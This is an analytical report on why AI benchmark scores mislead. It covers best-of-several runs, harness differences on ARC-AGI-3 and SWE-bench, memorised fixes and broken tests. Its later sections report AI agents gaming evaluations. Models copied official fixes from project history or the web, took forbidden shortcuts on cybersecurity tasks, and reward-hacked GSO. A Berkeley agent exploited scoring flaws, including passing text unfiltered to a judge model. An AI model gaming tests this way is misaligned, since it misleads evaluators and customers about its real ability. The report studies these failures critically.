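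The same calculation applies to rerunning one model. The previous section estimated the noise in a single GPT-5 run on GPQA Diamond at about 1.4 points. Publishing the best of 27 such runs would add about 2.8 points on average. Publishing the best of just three would add 1.2 points, enough to produce roughly the average gap between the developers' scores and Epoch AI's on that test. There is no evidence that the gap arose this way, and OpenAI's GPT-5 score looks like an average of several runs.

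*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that an undisclosed policy at LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, let a few developers test several model variants privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case it identified, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The study covered 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

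The researchers had a stake in the matter. In a passage Willison quotes, they say they began the study after entering their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticing that it came up for votes less often than proprietary models did. Their statistical argument holds regardless of who makes it.

LMArena rejected the conclusions of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. According to The Decoder, it argued that testing before release is a legitimate way to find the variant people like best, and that each provider decides how many variants to test. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, and said that the selection bias quickly disappears as new votes come in.

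They are right that the bias shrinks, because votes cast after the developer has chosen its variant have no selection bias. If 2,000 votes decided the choice and the variant goes on to collect 20,000 in total, the early votes are a tenth of the data and the bias falls to roughly a tenth of its original size. Part of the winner's lead may also be real, because actual variants differ in quality. But LMArena used to announce these models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. The first rank the public saw, which is the one that makes the news, could therefore rest largely on the votes that had decided the choice. Allowing everyone to test several variants is fairer to small developers, but the early scores remain too high.

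Reporting the highest score from any effort level, as OpenAI did for Astra, can have a milder version of the same effect. The highest score comes from the best setting if more effort really helps, but from the luckiest one if several settings are about equally good.

Some people suspected selection when Astra's published scores changed on launch day. The first version of the announcement gave Claude Fable 5.1 87.8% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. About three hours later the figure was 78%, and Fortune found 83% the next day. The announcement now gives 87.8% again. The tier has only 41 private problems, so the three percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, a difference of at most four. The standard error for the 87.8% score is about 5 points.

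Astra's own score on this test stayed at 97.6% throughout, so the changes briefly made its lead look much bigger. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that a developer can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that doing so is better for marketing. OpenAI also halved Astra's reported hallucination rate, from 4.2% to about 2%, before restoring the original figure. Not every change favoured OpenAI, as Fable 5.1's score on HealthBench Professional rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the settings often still change in the last days before a launch. He would like developers to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a new score reflects a correction or a lucky rerun.

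### What the table shows and leaves out

After settling on its scores, the developer decides which benchmarks to show. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded all 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond, were widely used. Developers sometimes described the same benchmark as testing different abilities.

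Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks to tell a story of progress more than to allow comparison. The figures show that comparison is difficult, but they are weaker evidence of cherry-picking because the collection includes models that make images, audio and video, which can't be expected to share many tests with a model that writes code. It also leaves out the technical documents in which developers often publish further results. It contains only what developers chose to publish, so it can't show which tests they ran but didn't report.

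The developer also chooses which scores to report for rival models. In the Astra table, OpenAI uses Claude's scores on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, from runs with the official settings rather than Anthropic's modified version of the tasks. But Claude's scores on BenchCAD, a design test, reflect three modifications by Anthropic. OpenAI discloses both choices in footnotes, but a reader who compares only the percentages will miss the difference.

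Reports on open-weight models have similar weaknesses. More than half of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed* copied rival scores, and only four said the developer had done more than one training run. Readers of the other 36 can't tell whether the published model was the only one trained or the best of several, though a second run may be too expensive for the largest models. Two language models read the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on these questions (0.73 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the counts are probably about right.

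A missing score often has an innocent explanation. The test may not apply to the model or may cost too much to run, or the model may refuse the questions. Developers also drop tests that have become too easy. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found no published scores for four leading models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or on the mathematics test MATH-500. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, has published scores of 90.6 and 98.6 on them. Counting the missing scores as failures would put Sarvam-105B ahead of the leading models. But on GPQA Diamond, Sarvam-105B scored 78.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1.

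## How much of an agentic score comes from the harness?

The harness does little more on a short test than pass on a question and collect the answer, but on a task of several hundred steps it also determines how much of its earlier work the model can use. This can change the score more than a new model generation does. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, and the model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

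### What a harness does between steps

A language model by itself retains nothing between requests, so the text of each new request must include whatever the model needs to know about earlier steps. ARC-AGI-3 illustrates this well because its games are simple to describe. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

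At each step, the official harness sends the model a brief instruction to play and win, the current grid as text, and a record of the game so far. The model reasons in private, then writes a reply that names an action and may include notes. As in the SymPy repair, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the next request. The harness also needs rules for finding the action in the reply. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, it accepts either an action named in ordinary text or a structured reply with exactly one action, and it prompts the model again if the structured reply is invalid.

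The record of earlier steps can include the model's private reasoning or only its visible replies. If it includes only the replies, the model can see at the next step which key it pressed, but not what the keypress was meant to test. It has to work out the game again from the moves and any notes it wrote.

On a long task, the record also outgrows the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. The simplest remedy is truncation, where the harness deletes the oldest messages. Another is compaction, where the system replaces them with a summary. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness truncated the record at 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 grids. Claude Opus 4.8 once spent about 490 actions on a single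 level, and under this limit the harness would have deleted more than nine-tenths of them by the end.

The official harness offers no tools, but others let the model run code, search a log of the game or keep files. The harness is a large part of the system under test when it offers as much as the one in Karten's *Continual Harness*, which lets the model store memories, write reusable skills, hand work to subagents and revise its own prompt while it plays.

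Finally, a harness has to limit how long a model runs. ARC Prize ends each level once the model has taken five times as many actions as a typical human needs. It also limits spending, usually to $10,000, and when Opus 4.8 exceeded that, it announced a fixed maximum for each game. A spending limit mostly hurts models that waste tokens, and a harness that makes a model rethink the game at every step wastes many of them.

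### Why memory affects this score so much

ARC-AGI-3 scores how efficiently the model plays as well as how far it gets. If a human needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, then the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a small bonus, up to a cap, for using fewer actions than the human. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize therefore thinks it loses very little by stopping there.

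Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels are weighted 1 to 5, and the score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A model that finishes only the first three levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

Because of the squaring, a poor memory lowers the score sharply. A model that finishes every level but uses 40% more actions than the human, because it keeps repeating experiments it has already done, scores 51%. Thinking doesn't lower the score, since only moves in the game count as actions. A model with access to a computer can therefore write a program that imitates the game, try out a hundred plans in it, and play only the one that works.

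ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The average player scores below 100%, and OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games to test commercial models. It doesn't publish them, but it has to send them to the developers' servers, so some could leak. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones with the official harness.

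OpenAI was surprised that a model with strong results in mathematics did so badly, and looked through some of the games. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI then reran the public games through its own interface with retained reasoning and compaction turned on. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

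OpenAI didn't publish a score for each setting, so we can't tell which one helped more. It reports that Sol thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent strategies when its reasoning was retained, and that compaction then raised the score further. Both explanations make sense given how the test works, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in the conclusion and chose these settings after seeing a disappointing score.

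ARC Prize had already found part of the problem. In a thread announcing *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it said that OpenAI's and Google's models, unlike the others, tended to reply with a bare action and no notes. The original prompt said the reply would carry over to the next turn, but only implied that models should use it for notes. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to make this explicit. It didn't retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Scores from before and after 1 June therefore come from slightly different harnesses, and the older scores of OpenAI's and Google's models are probably a little low.

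The harness makes it hard to diagnose a model from its failures, because a model that can't learn from one move to the next looks much the same in the logs as a model whose harness keeps discarding its notes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding agents to compare the models' recorded reasoning with a correct strategy for each game and find out how the models went wrong. OpenAI says this analysis inspired its own investigation, which attributed much of the confusion to the harness.

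### Did Sol beat Claude Opus 5?

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.16% on the semi-private games five days before OpenAI published its experiment. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts that score beside OpenAI's 38.3%, but the two are not comparable because the runs differed in almost every way.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, 38.3% | Claude Opus 5, 30.16% |
|---|---|---|
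| Games | 25 public | 55 semi-private |
| Harness | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | ARC Prize's official one |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | High |
| Who ran it | OpenAI | ARC Prize |

The choice of games could matter as much as the harness. With the official harness, Sol scored about 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, 38.3% on the public games would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private ones, well below Opus 5's score. This is only a rough guess, because the ratio comes from two low scores and could differ a lot for a model that finishes more levels.

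In April and June, ARC Prize described the public games as easier by design than the semi-private ones. The November copy of its testing policy describes them as harder, and allows for a difference of up to 15 points between the two scores. ARC Prize also reported that one prize-winner in its own competition found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict a place on the leaderboard.

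The difference in effort probably worked against Anthropic. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test only the High setting, so this run doesn't show what the maximum setting would have scored. The two official scores also may not have been entirely comparable. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

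The experiment shows that the official harness substantially lowered Sol's score. But OpenAI didn't give Opus 5 the same help, so the result doesn't establish that Sol was better than Opus 5.

### Astra with and without its memory

ARC Prize took the criticism seriously, and by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it had two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses each developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction, the same two settings as in July.

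ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results and costs for both harnesses on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
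| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six runs, and they come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, Astra scores between 36 and 81 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. Its score varies by up to 45 points across effort levels with the Standard harness, but stays almost the same with the Provider Adapter. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scores 34 points more with the Provider Adapter than it does at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

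The Provider Adapter is also cheaper at every effort level. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses, and on those it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, there were 480 combinations in total. Since Astra solved nearly all of them with the adapter, it probably solved only about a third with the Standard harness. Its lower scores with that harness would then come mostly from getting stuck rather than from finishing games inefficiently.

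With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off but only 17.5% at low reasoning effort. This is probably because with reasoning off, the model works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, its reasoning is hidden and the harness discards it. At high effort, the model may reason well enough to make up for the loss. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and each score comes from a single run, so some of the difference could be chance.

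Single runs are a smaller problem for the main comparison, because luck can't plausibly explain a difference of 36 points at the top effort level and more at all the others. But each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so the Provider Adapter scores differ by less than two games, which is too little to conclude from this table that high effort is better than maximum.

ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of each semi-private run at $10,000, and ARC Prize says in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that it shows only systems that stay below that amount. All twelve Astra runs cost more, and the most expensive cost almost five times the limit. ARC Prize evidently waived the limit. Enforcing it would probably have lowered the Standard scores more, because those runs were more expensive.

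### Did the official harness change between July and September?

Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% are comparable only if ARC Prize used the same harness for both. Judging by the published descriptions, it did. According to OpenAI, the July harness let the model read its past moves and brief notes, but not the private reasoning behind them. The September description of the Standard harness is essentially the same, and ARC Prize mentions no change when it introduces the Astra results.

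The name is new, however. In April, the foundation said its official leaderboard would use no harness, meaning only a bare loop and a fixed prompt. The September description also leaves out how the harness now handles a record that grows too long. The spending limit is another uncertainty, though it probably had little effect on either model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the cost of Sol's full run at close to $20,000, so ARC Prize doesn't seem to have held Sol to the $10,000 limit either.

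The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months is therefore probably a real improvement in the model.

### The comparison that the press printed

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the new model with gains that came from the new harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made it. TNW had also repeated the claim that Astra had reached human parity, which is based on Astra using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That result was also achieved with the Provider Adapter.

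ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gave both in its opening paragraph. OpenAI's announcement said that Astra "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%.

The reported top score has varied. According to TNW, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The live announcement gave 99.99% when TNW checked it, and ARC Prize's results table now lists the GPT-6 family at 99.95%. These differences are tiny, but the change from 98.6% suggests that OpenAI switched from the score at maximum effort to the best score at any effort. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, but the published table lists 62.7%.

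ARC Prize promised to label each result with its harness, but its *Results* table, which runs to 20 November 2026, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per release without naming the harness. The scores are 7.78% for GPT-5.6, 30.16% for Opus 5, 99.95% for GPT-6, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2. The GPT-6 score must come from the Provider Adapter, because its Standard score was 62.7%. Readers who compare these scores will be making the same comparison the press made in September.

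### What an outsider's harness can do with Opus 5

Other companies have used ARC-AGI-3 to advertise their own harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its open-source toolkit raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The harness writes the current grid to one file and adds every past grid to another. Opus 5 can search the files, write and run programs, and then submit a list of moves. The harness plays the moves, records the results and calls the model again, until every level is complete.

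The 99.95% almost certainly comes from the public games, while the 30.16% comes from the semi-private ones. Strands doesn't say which games it used, but it says the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", and the public set has 25 games. The semi-private set has 55, and ARC Prize doesn't give it to vendors to test on.

A high score on the public games is weak evidence because anyone can study them while designing a harness. ARC Prize illustrated the weakness by releasing a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Strands did not replay human moves, and its published code makes its result easier to check than most vendors' claims.

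It's also doubtful that this is just the harness that developers "ship to production every day". The code uses tools from PRO-LONG, a research harness whose makers helped ARC Prize look for weaknesses in the test before its release, and the company acknowledges that it built on that research. Developers may use the general toolkit daily, but the part that stores grids and submits moves is tailored to this test. Still, the claim that a harness can greatly improve Opus 5's play is credible. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia also got the model through every level.

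Memory can even pass on answers. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes a vendor's experiment in which a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 with notes that GPT-5.6 had written while playing. The higher figure means little as an ARC-AGI-3 score, because the test is supposed to measure how well a player copes with a game it has never seen. Sharing notes this way may still save money at a company where the same jobs recur.

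ARC Prize tested early on whether a harness that worked well on some games would work on others. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tried these on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another, it scored 0% with and without it. The foundation concluded that the benefits of such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The example doesn't quite support that, because neither game was among the original three, and the harness carried over very well to one of them. The result is still a good reason to distrust scores from a handful of games, but it isn't evidence that harnesses only memorise.

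### How large is the effect on software repair?

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because the model has to learn everything about a game while playing it, and with the Standard harness it can keep what it learns only in its notes. By contrast, an agent that repairs software can open a file to check an earlier edit it has lost track of.

The harness still makes a considerable difference on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. It considers the effect especially large for weaker models. These are the largest differences it found, but they are two to three times the five-point gap between developers' and outsiders' scores in the SPAR comparison. Different harnesses could easily produce a gap of that size without any exaggeration by the developer. Retaining the reasoning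 seems to matter less here than on ARC-AGI-3, as OpenAI reports a gain of at most 3% from the interface that makes this possible.

A difference in harness can make a developer's claim look false, as it did in an older dispute over OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 48.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but in January 2025 the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got about 30%. The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general* attributes the difference to the harness. OpenAI had used Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed procedure for finding and fixing the fault, while Cuadron had used OpenHands, which lets the model decide what to do next. With 500 tasks, the standard error of each score is about two points, so chance can't explain a gap of about 19 points.

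Cuadron objected that OpenHands was the accepted standard at the time and that OpenAI had chosen not to use it. He suspected that a rigid procedure favours models that have memorised the solutions. That's possible, but a model that reasons well about code and plans badly over many steps would also produce these two scores, because Agentless does the planning for it. Both scores were accurate for what they measured. Cuadron's 30% would have been more useful to a customer who wanted an independent agent, and OpenAI's 48.9% to one who wanted to build o1 into a fixed process.

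A harness shared by every model can still favor the one its designers used while building it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in Cuadron's OpenHands test with 53%, and The Decoder suggests that this may be because the model had helped to develop the procedure.

The machines that run the agent's commands also affect the score, although Epoch AI considers them a smaller influence than the harness unless something breaks. Infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified. Like the tasks that Epoch AI leaves out, the missing 23 make the score on the full set uncertain, in this case by up to 4.6 points. Faulty tasks in the benchmark add further uncertainty.

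### One harness for everyone, or each developer's own?

A common harness removes one possible cause of a difference in scores. If Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8% with the same prompt, the same memory and no tools, the difference has to come from the models or their settings. ARC Prize also uses a common harness because it wants to measure general intelligence. If the harness were full of clever strategies, the score would partly reflect the intelligence of whoever wrote them. The people ARC Prize tests get no tools, training or advice, and the foundation thinks a truly general system shouldn't need that sort of help either.

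OpenAI replies that the common harness tests its models in a condition that hardly any customer encounters. It trains them to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. If so, removing that reasoning puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, even though every model gets the same harness. The June change of prompt supports this argument, because the bare loop rewarded models that happened to write out their reasoning, which has little to do with intelligence.

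A developer who customises the harness can keep adjusting the prompt and checking the score until the harness fits the test better than it fits any real work. Epoch AI warns of this and suggests choosing the harness to suit the purpose. A simple standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but measuring the most that current systems can do requires a leading product such as Claude Code. Artificial Analysis similarly reports a coding score for Astra in Codex, which makes clear that the score is for the model and harness together.

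Chollet proposed a sensible rule in his response to OpenAI's results, which The Decoder reported. He said that a harness is unacceptable if it was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but that general settings are acceptable if the developer didn't design them for the test and every customer can use them. He accepted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between developers, but thought it tolerable as long as the settings and the cost are clear. This rule allows the Provider Adapter but not the Duke harness. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a setting is available to everyone, but it is harder for them to check whether the developer designed it with the benchmark in mind.

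The boundary between model and harness will also move. In its paper, ARC Prize expects the best ideas from independent harnesses to end up inside the models or behind the developers' interfaces, where no common harness can remove them. It gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into o1. Some of this shift has already happened with retained reasoning and compaction.

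The Standard score is therefore better for comparing models, although it underestimates those that rely on private reasoning. The Provider Adapter score is a better predictor of what Astra can do in a product that uses OpenAI's settings. A developer who builds an agent on Astra without those settings should expect a result closer to the Standard score, at a higher price.

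## Can an agent score well without doing the task?

When a developer and an outside evaluator get the same score, this shows that the result is repeatable. The score can still misrepresent the model's ability, because both may have run the same faulty test. In the kernS repair described earlier, for example, the model may remember the human fix from its training data. Contamination like this occurs when test questions or answers are in the training data or the model can access them during the test. The hidden tests may also be defective, accepting a bad fix or rejecting a good one. Or the agent may pass by exploiting the scoring instead of repairing the function, which researchers call reward hacking.

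Contamination and reward hacking can overlap. If a copy of the human fix is in the container, the test is contaminated whether or not the agent looks for it. An agent that finds the copy and submits it is reward hacking.

All of these faults remain when an independent evaluator reruns the benchmark, because the model has still memorized the fixes and the benchmark's tests still grade some answers incorrectly.

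### Fixes the model remembers

The bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and their fixes were online before the benchmark existed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and defective tests as the reasons.

OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's private reasoning shows that it remembered edit_only from the release notes of Django, the web framework it was repairing. A programmer who didn't know about the parameter could have written a good fix and still failed the tests.

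OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers, and it had 15 turns to find a prompt that made the other model reproduce what it had memorized. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini recited a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

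Since GPT-5 knew the answers, it could have revealed them in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand, so the experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so as a rough estimate, contamination added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score if it solved them all from memory. For comparison, the best published score had risen by only 6.0 points in the previous six months.

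### Tests that reject good work

In the other half of its investigation, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a particular implementation that the description didn't specify. In 26, the tests checked for something the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other problems.

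One task is to change Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description, so a working solution fails if it names the function differently. Another task comes from a change to SymPy that fixed three bugs. The tests cover all three, although the description covers only one. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug but failed because of the other two.

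The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests can cause such failures, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The tests for those tasks are probably not too strict, since o3 passed them consistently, but they could be too lenient.

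Some evidence suggests that the tests are too easy to pass. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three of the projects reviewed agents' fixes for 95 of the 500 tasks, along with the original human fixes for comparison. The maintainers would have rejected many fixes that had passed the tests. Maintainers may reject working code because of its style, so those fixes were not necessarily all wrong. But a customer who expects code that is ready to use will get less than the score suggests.

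OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Coding agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731), and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% were unsolvable. The two audits are compatible because "unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken".

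Broken tasks can raise or lower an agent's score. Strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions make a good agent fail, while tests that check too little let an incomplete fix pass. Insufficient checking was the engineers' most common choice of problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the agents' most common choice in 4.1%.

Models can still pass many of the broken tasks. The top score OpenAI cites is 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. At most about 69 of these had tests that check too little. The model passed at least 36 others despite an unfair test or a poor description, and may have done so by guessing what the tests required, remembering the fix or looking it up.

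### Can software find the defects?

Audits like OpenAI's take a lot of expert time. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave much of the work to an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent reads a task's instructions, environment and tests, and records the problems it finds and the files that show them. It examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found that 25.7% of the tasks had a major problem, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The rate was 14.1% for coding benchmarks, 20.6% for agentic benchmarks and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks.

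Removing the faulty tasks changed the ranking of the models and raised their average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. On these two benchmarks, the defects seem to lower scores more than they raise them.

The auditor also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked it against 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed in their benchmark. An older Claude model found 14 of them and made ten other findings, some of which may be real problems that the maintainers had missed. On seven tasks outside the repairs, reviewers confirmed eight of 11 findings. In these checks the auditor could also see recordings of agents attempting the tasks, which it didn't have for the survey of 168 benchmarks. The 25.7% is therefore a rough estimate, but a tool like this could still save experts time by showing them where to look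 first.

### Fixes left within reach

An agent can score well on a coding benchmark without remembering a fix if it can look the fix up during the test. At the start of 2026, IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder, an open-weight coding model with a very high score on SWE-bench Verified. The lab also published transcripts of the test. People who read them found that the test containers still held each project's later history, and that the agent had searched it for the official fixes.

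IQuestLab probably made an honest mistake, since it published the evidence itself. The benchmark's maintainers had made a similar one, believing their code hid the later history when it didn't. Anyone who reran the model in the same containers would have got a similar score and seemed to confirm the claim. Epoch AI's containers, which have no later history and no network connection, would have prevented the lookups. Product Hunt's *IQuest Coder* lists a score of 76.2% but not whether the agent could see the later history.

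The same thing happened on SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, the coding-tool maker Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

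The 63% of successes that used a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points. So Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking anything up. Some of the remaining 73% may still come from memory, which sealing the container doesn't affect. Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, but reported a similar drop for it.

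Government evaluators have the same problem. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own transcripts for signs of cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, it found three cases of GPT-5 using a solution from the internet, one of o3 doing so, and none for the other models it tested. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, points out that loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that follow the intended rules.

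### How often agents exploit the scoring

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to test how high it could score on benchmarks without doing the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of eight agentic benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

daily.dev summarises the seven kinds of weakness the team found. Some benchmarks didn't separate the agent from the program that marks its work, or supplied the answers along with the tests. Some marking programs ran the agent's input as code, trusted the output of code the agent controlled, or passed its text unfiltered to a language model acting as judge. Others accepted answers that matched only loosely, or had mistakes in the scoring itself.

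The study shows how insecure these benchmarks were, but the team had designed its agent to attack them. Ordinary models have no such instructions, so we can't tell from the results how much of their scores came from exploits.

Ordinary models sometimes cheat. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models through cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, without prompting them to cheat, and counted the runs in which they took a forbidden action, a shortcut or a workaround. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. With that many runs, each rate has a standard error of one to two percentage points. The difference between the highest and lowest is therefore probably real, but GPT-5.4 may not cheat more than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.6%.

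Some of these attempts may have failed. But on GSO, a test in which models make software run faster, *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks (cheating) that the benchmark's correctness tests didn't catch. GSO now also uses a separate detector.

### One model, three time horizons

An evaluator that catches a model cheating has to decide how to score the run. When METR, a nonprofit research group, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it found that this decision can affect the result more than anything else in the test.

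A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that it isn't how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It records how often the model succeeds at each task, fits a curve relating success to length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

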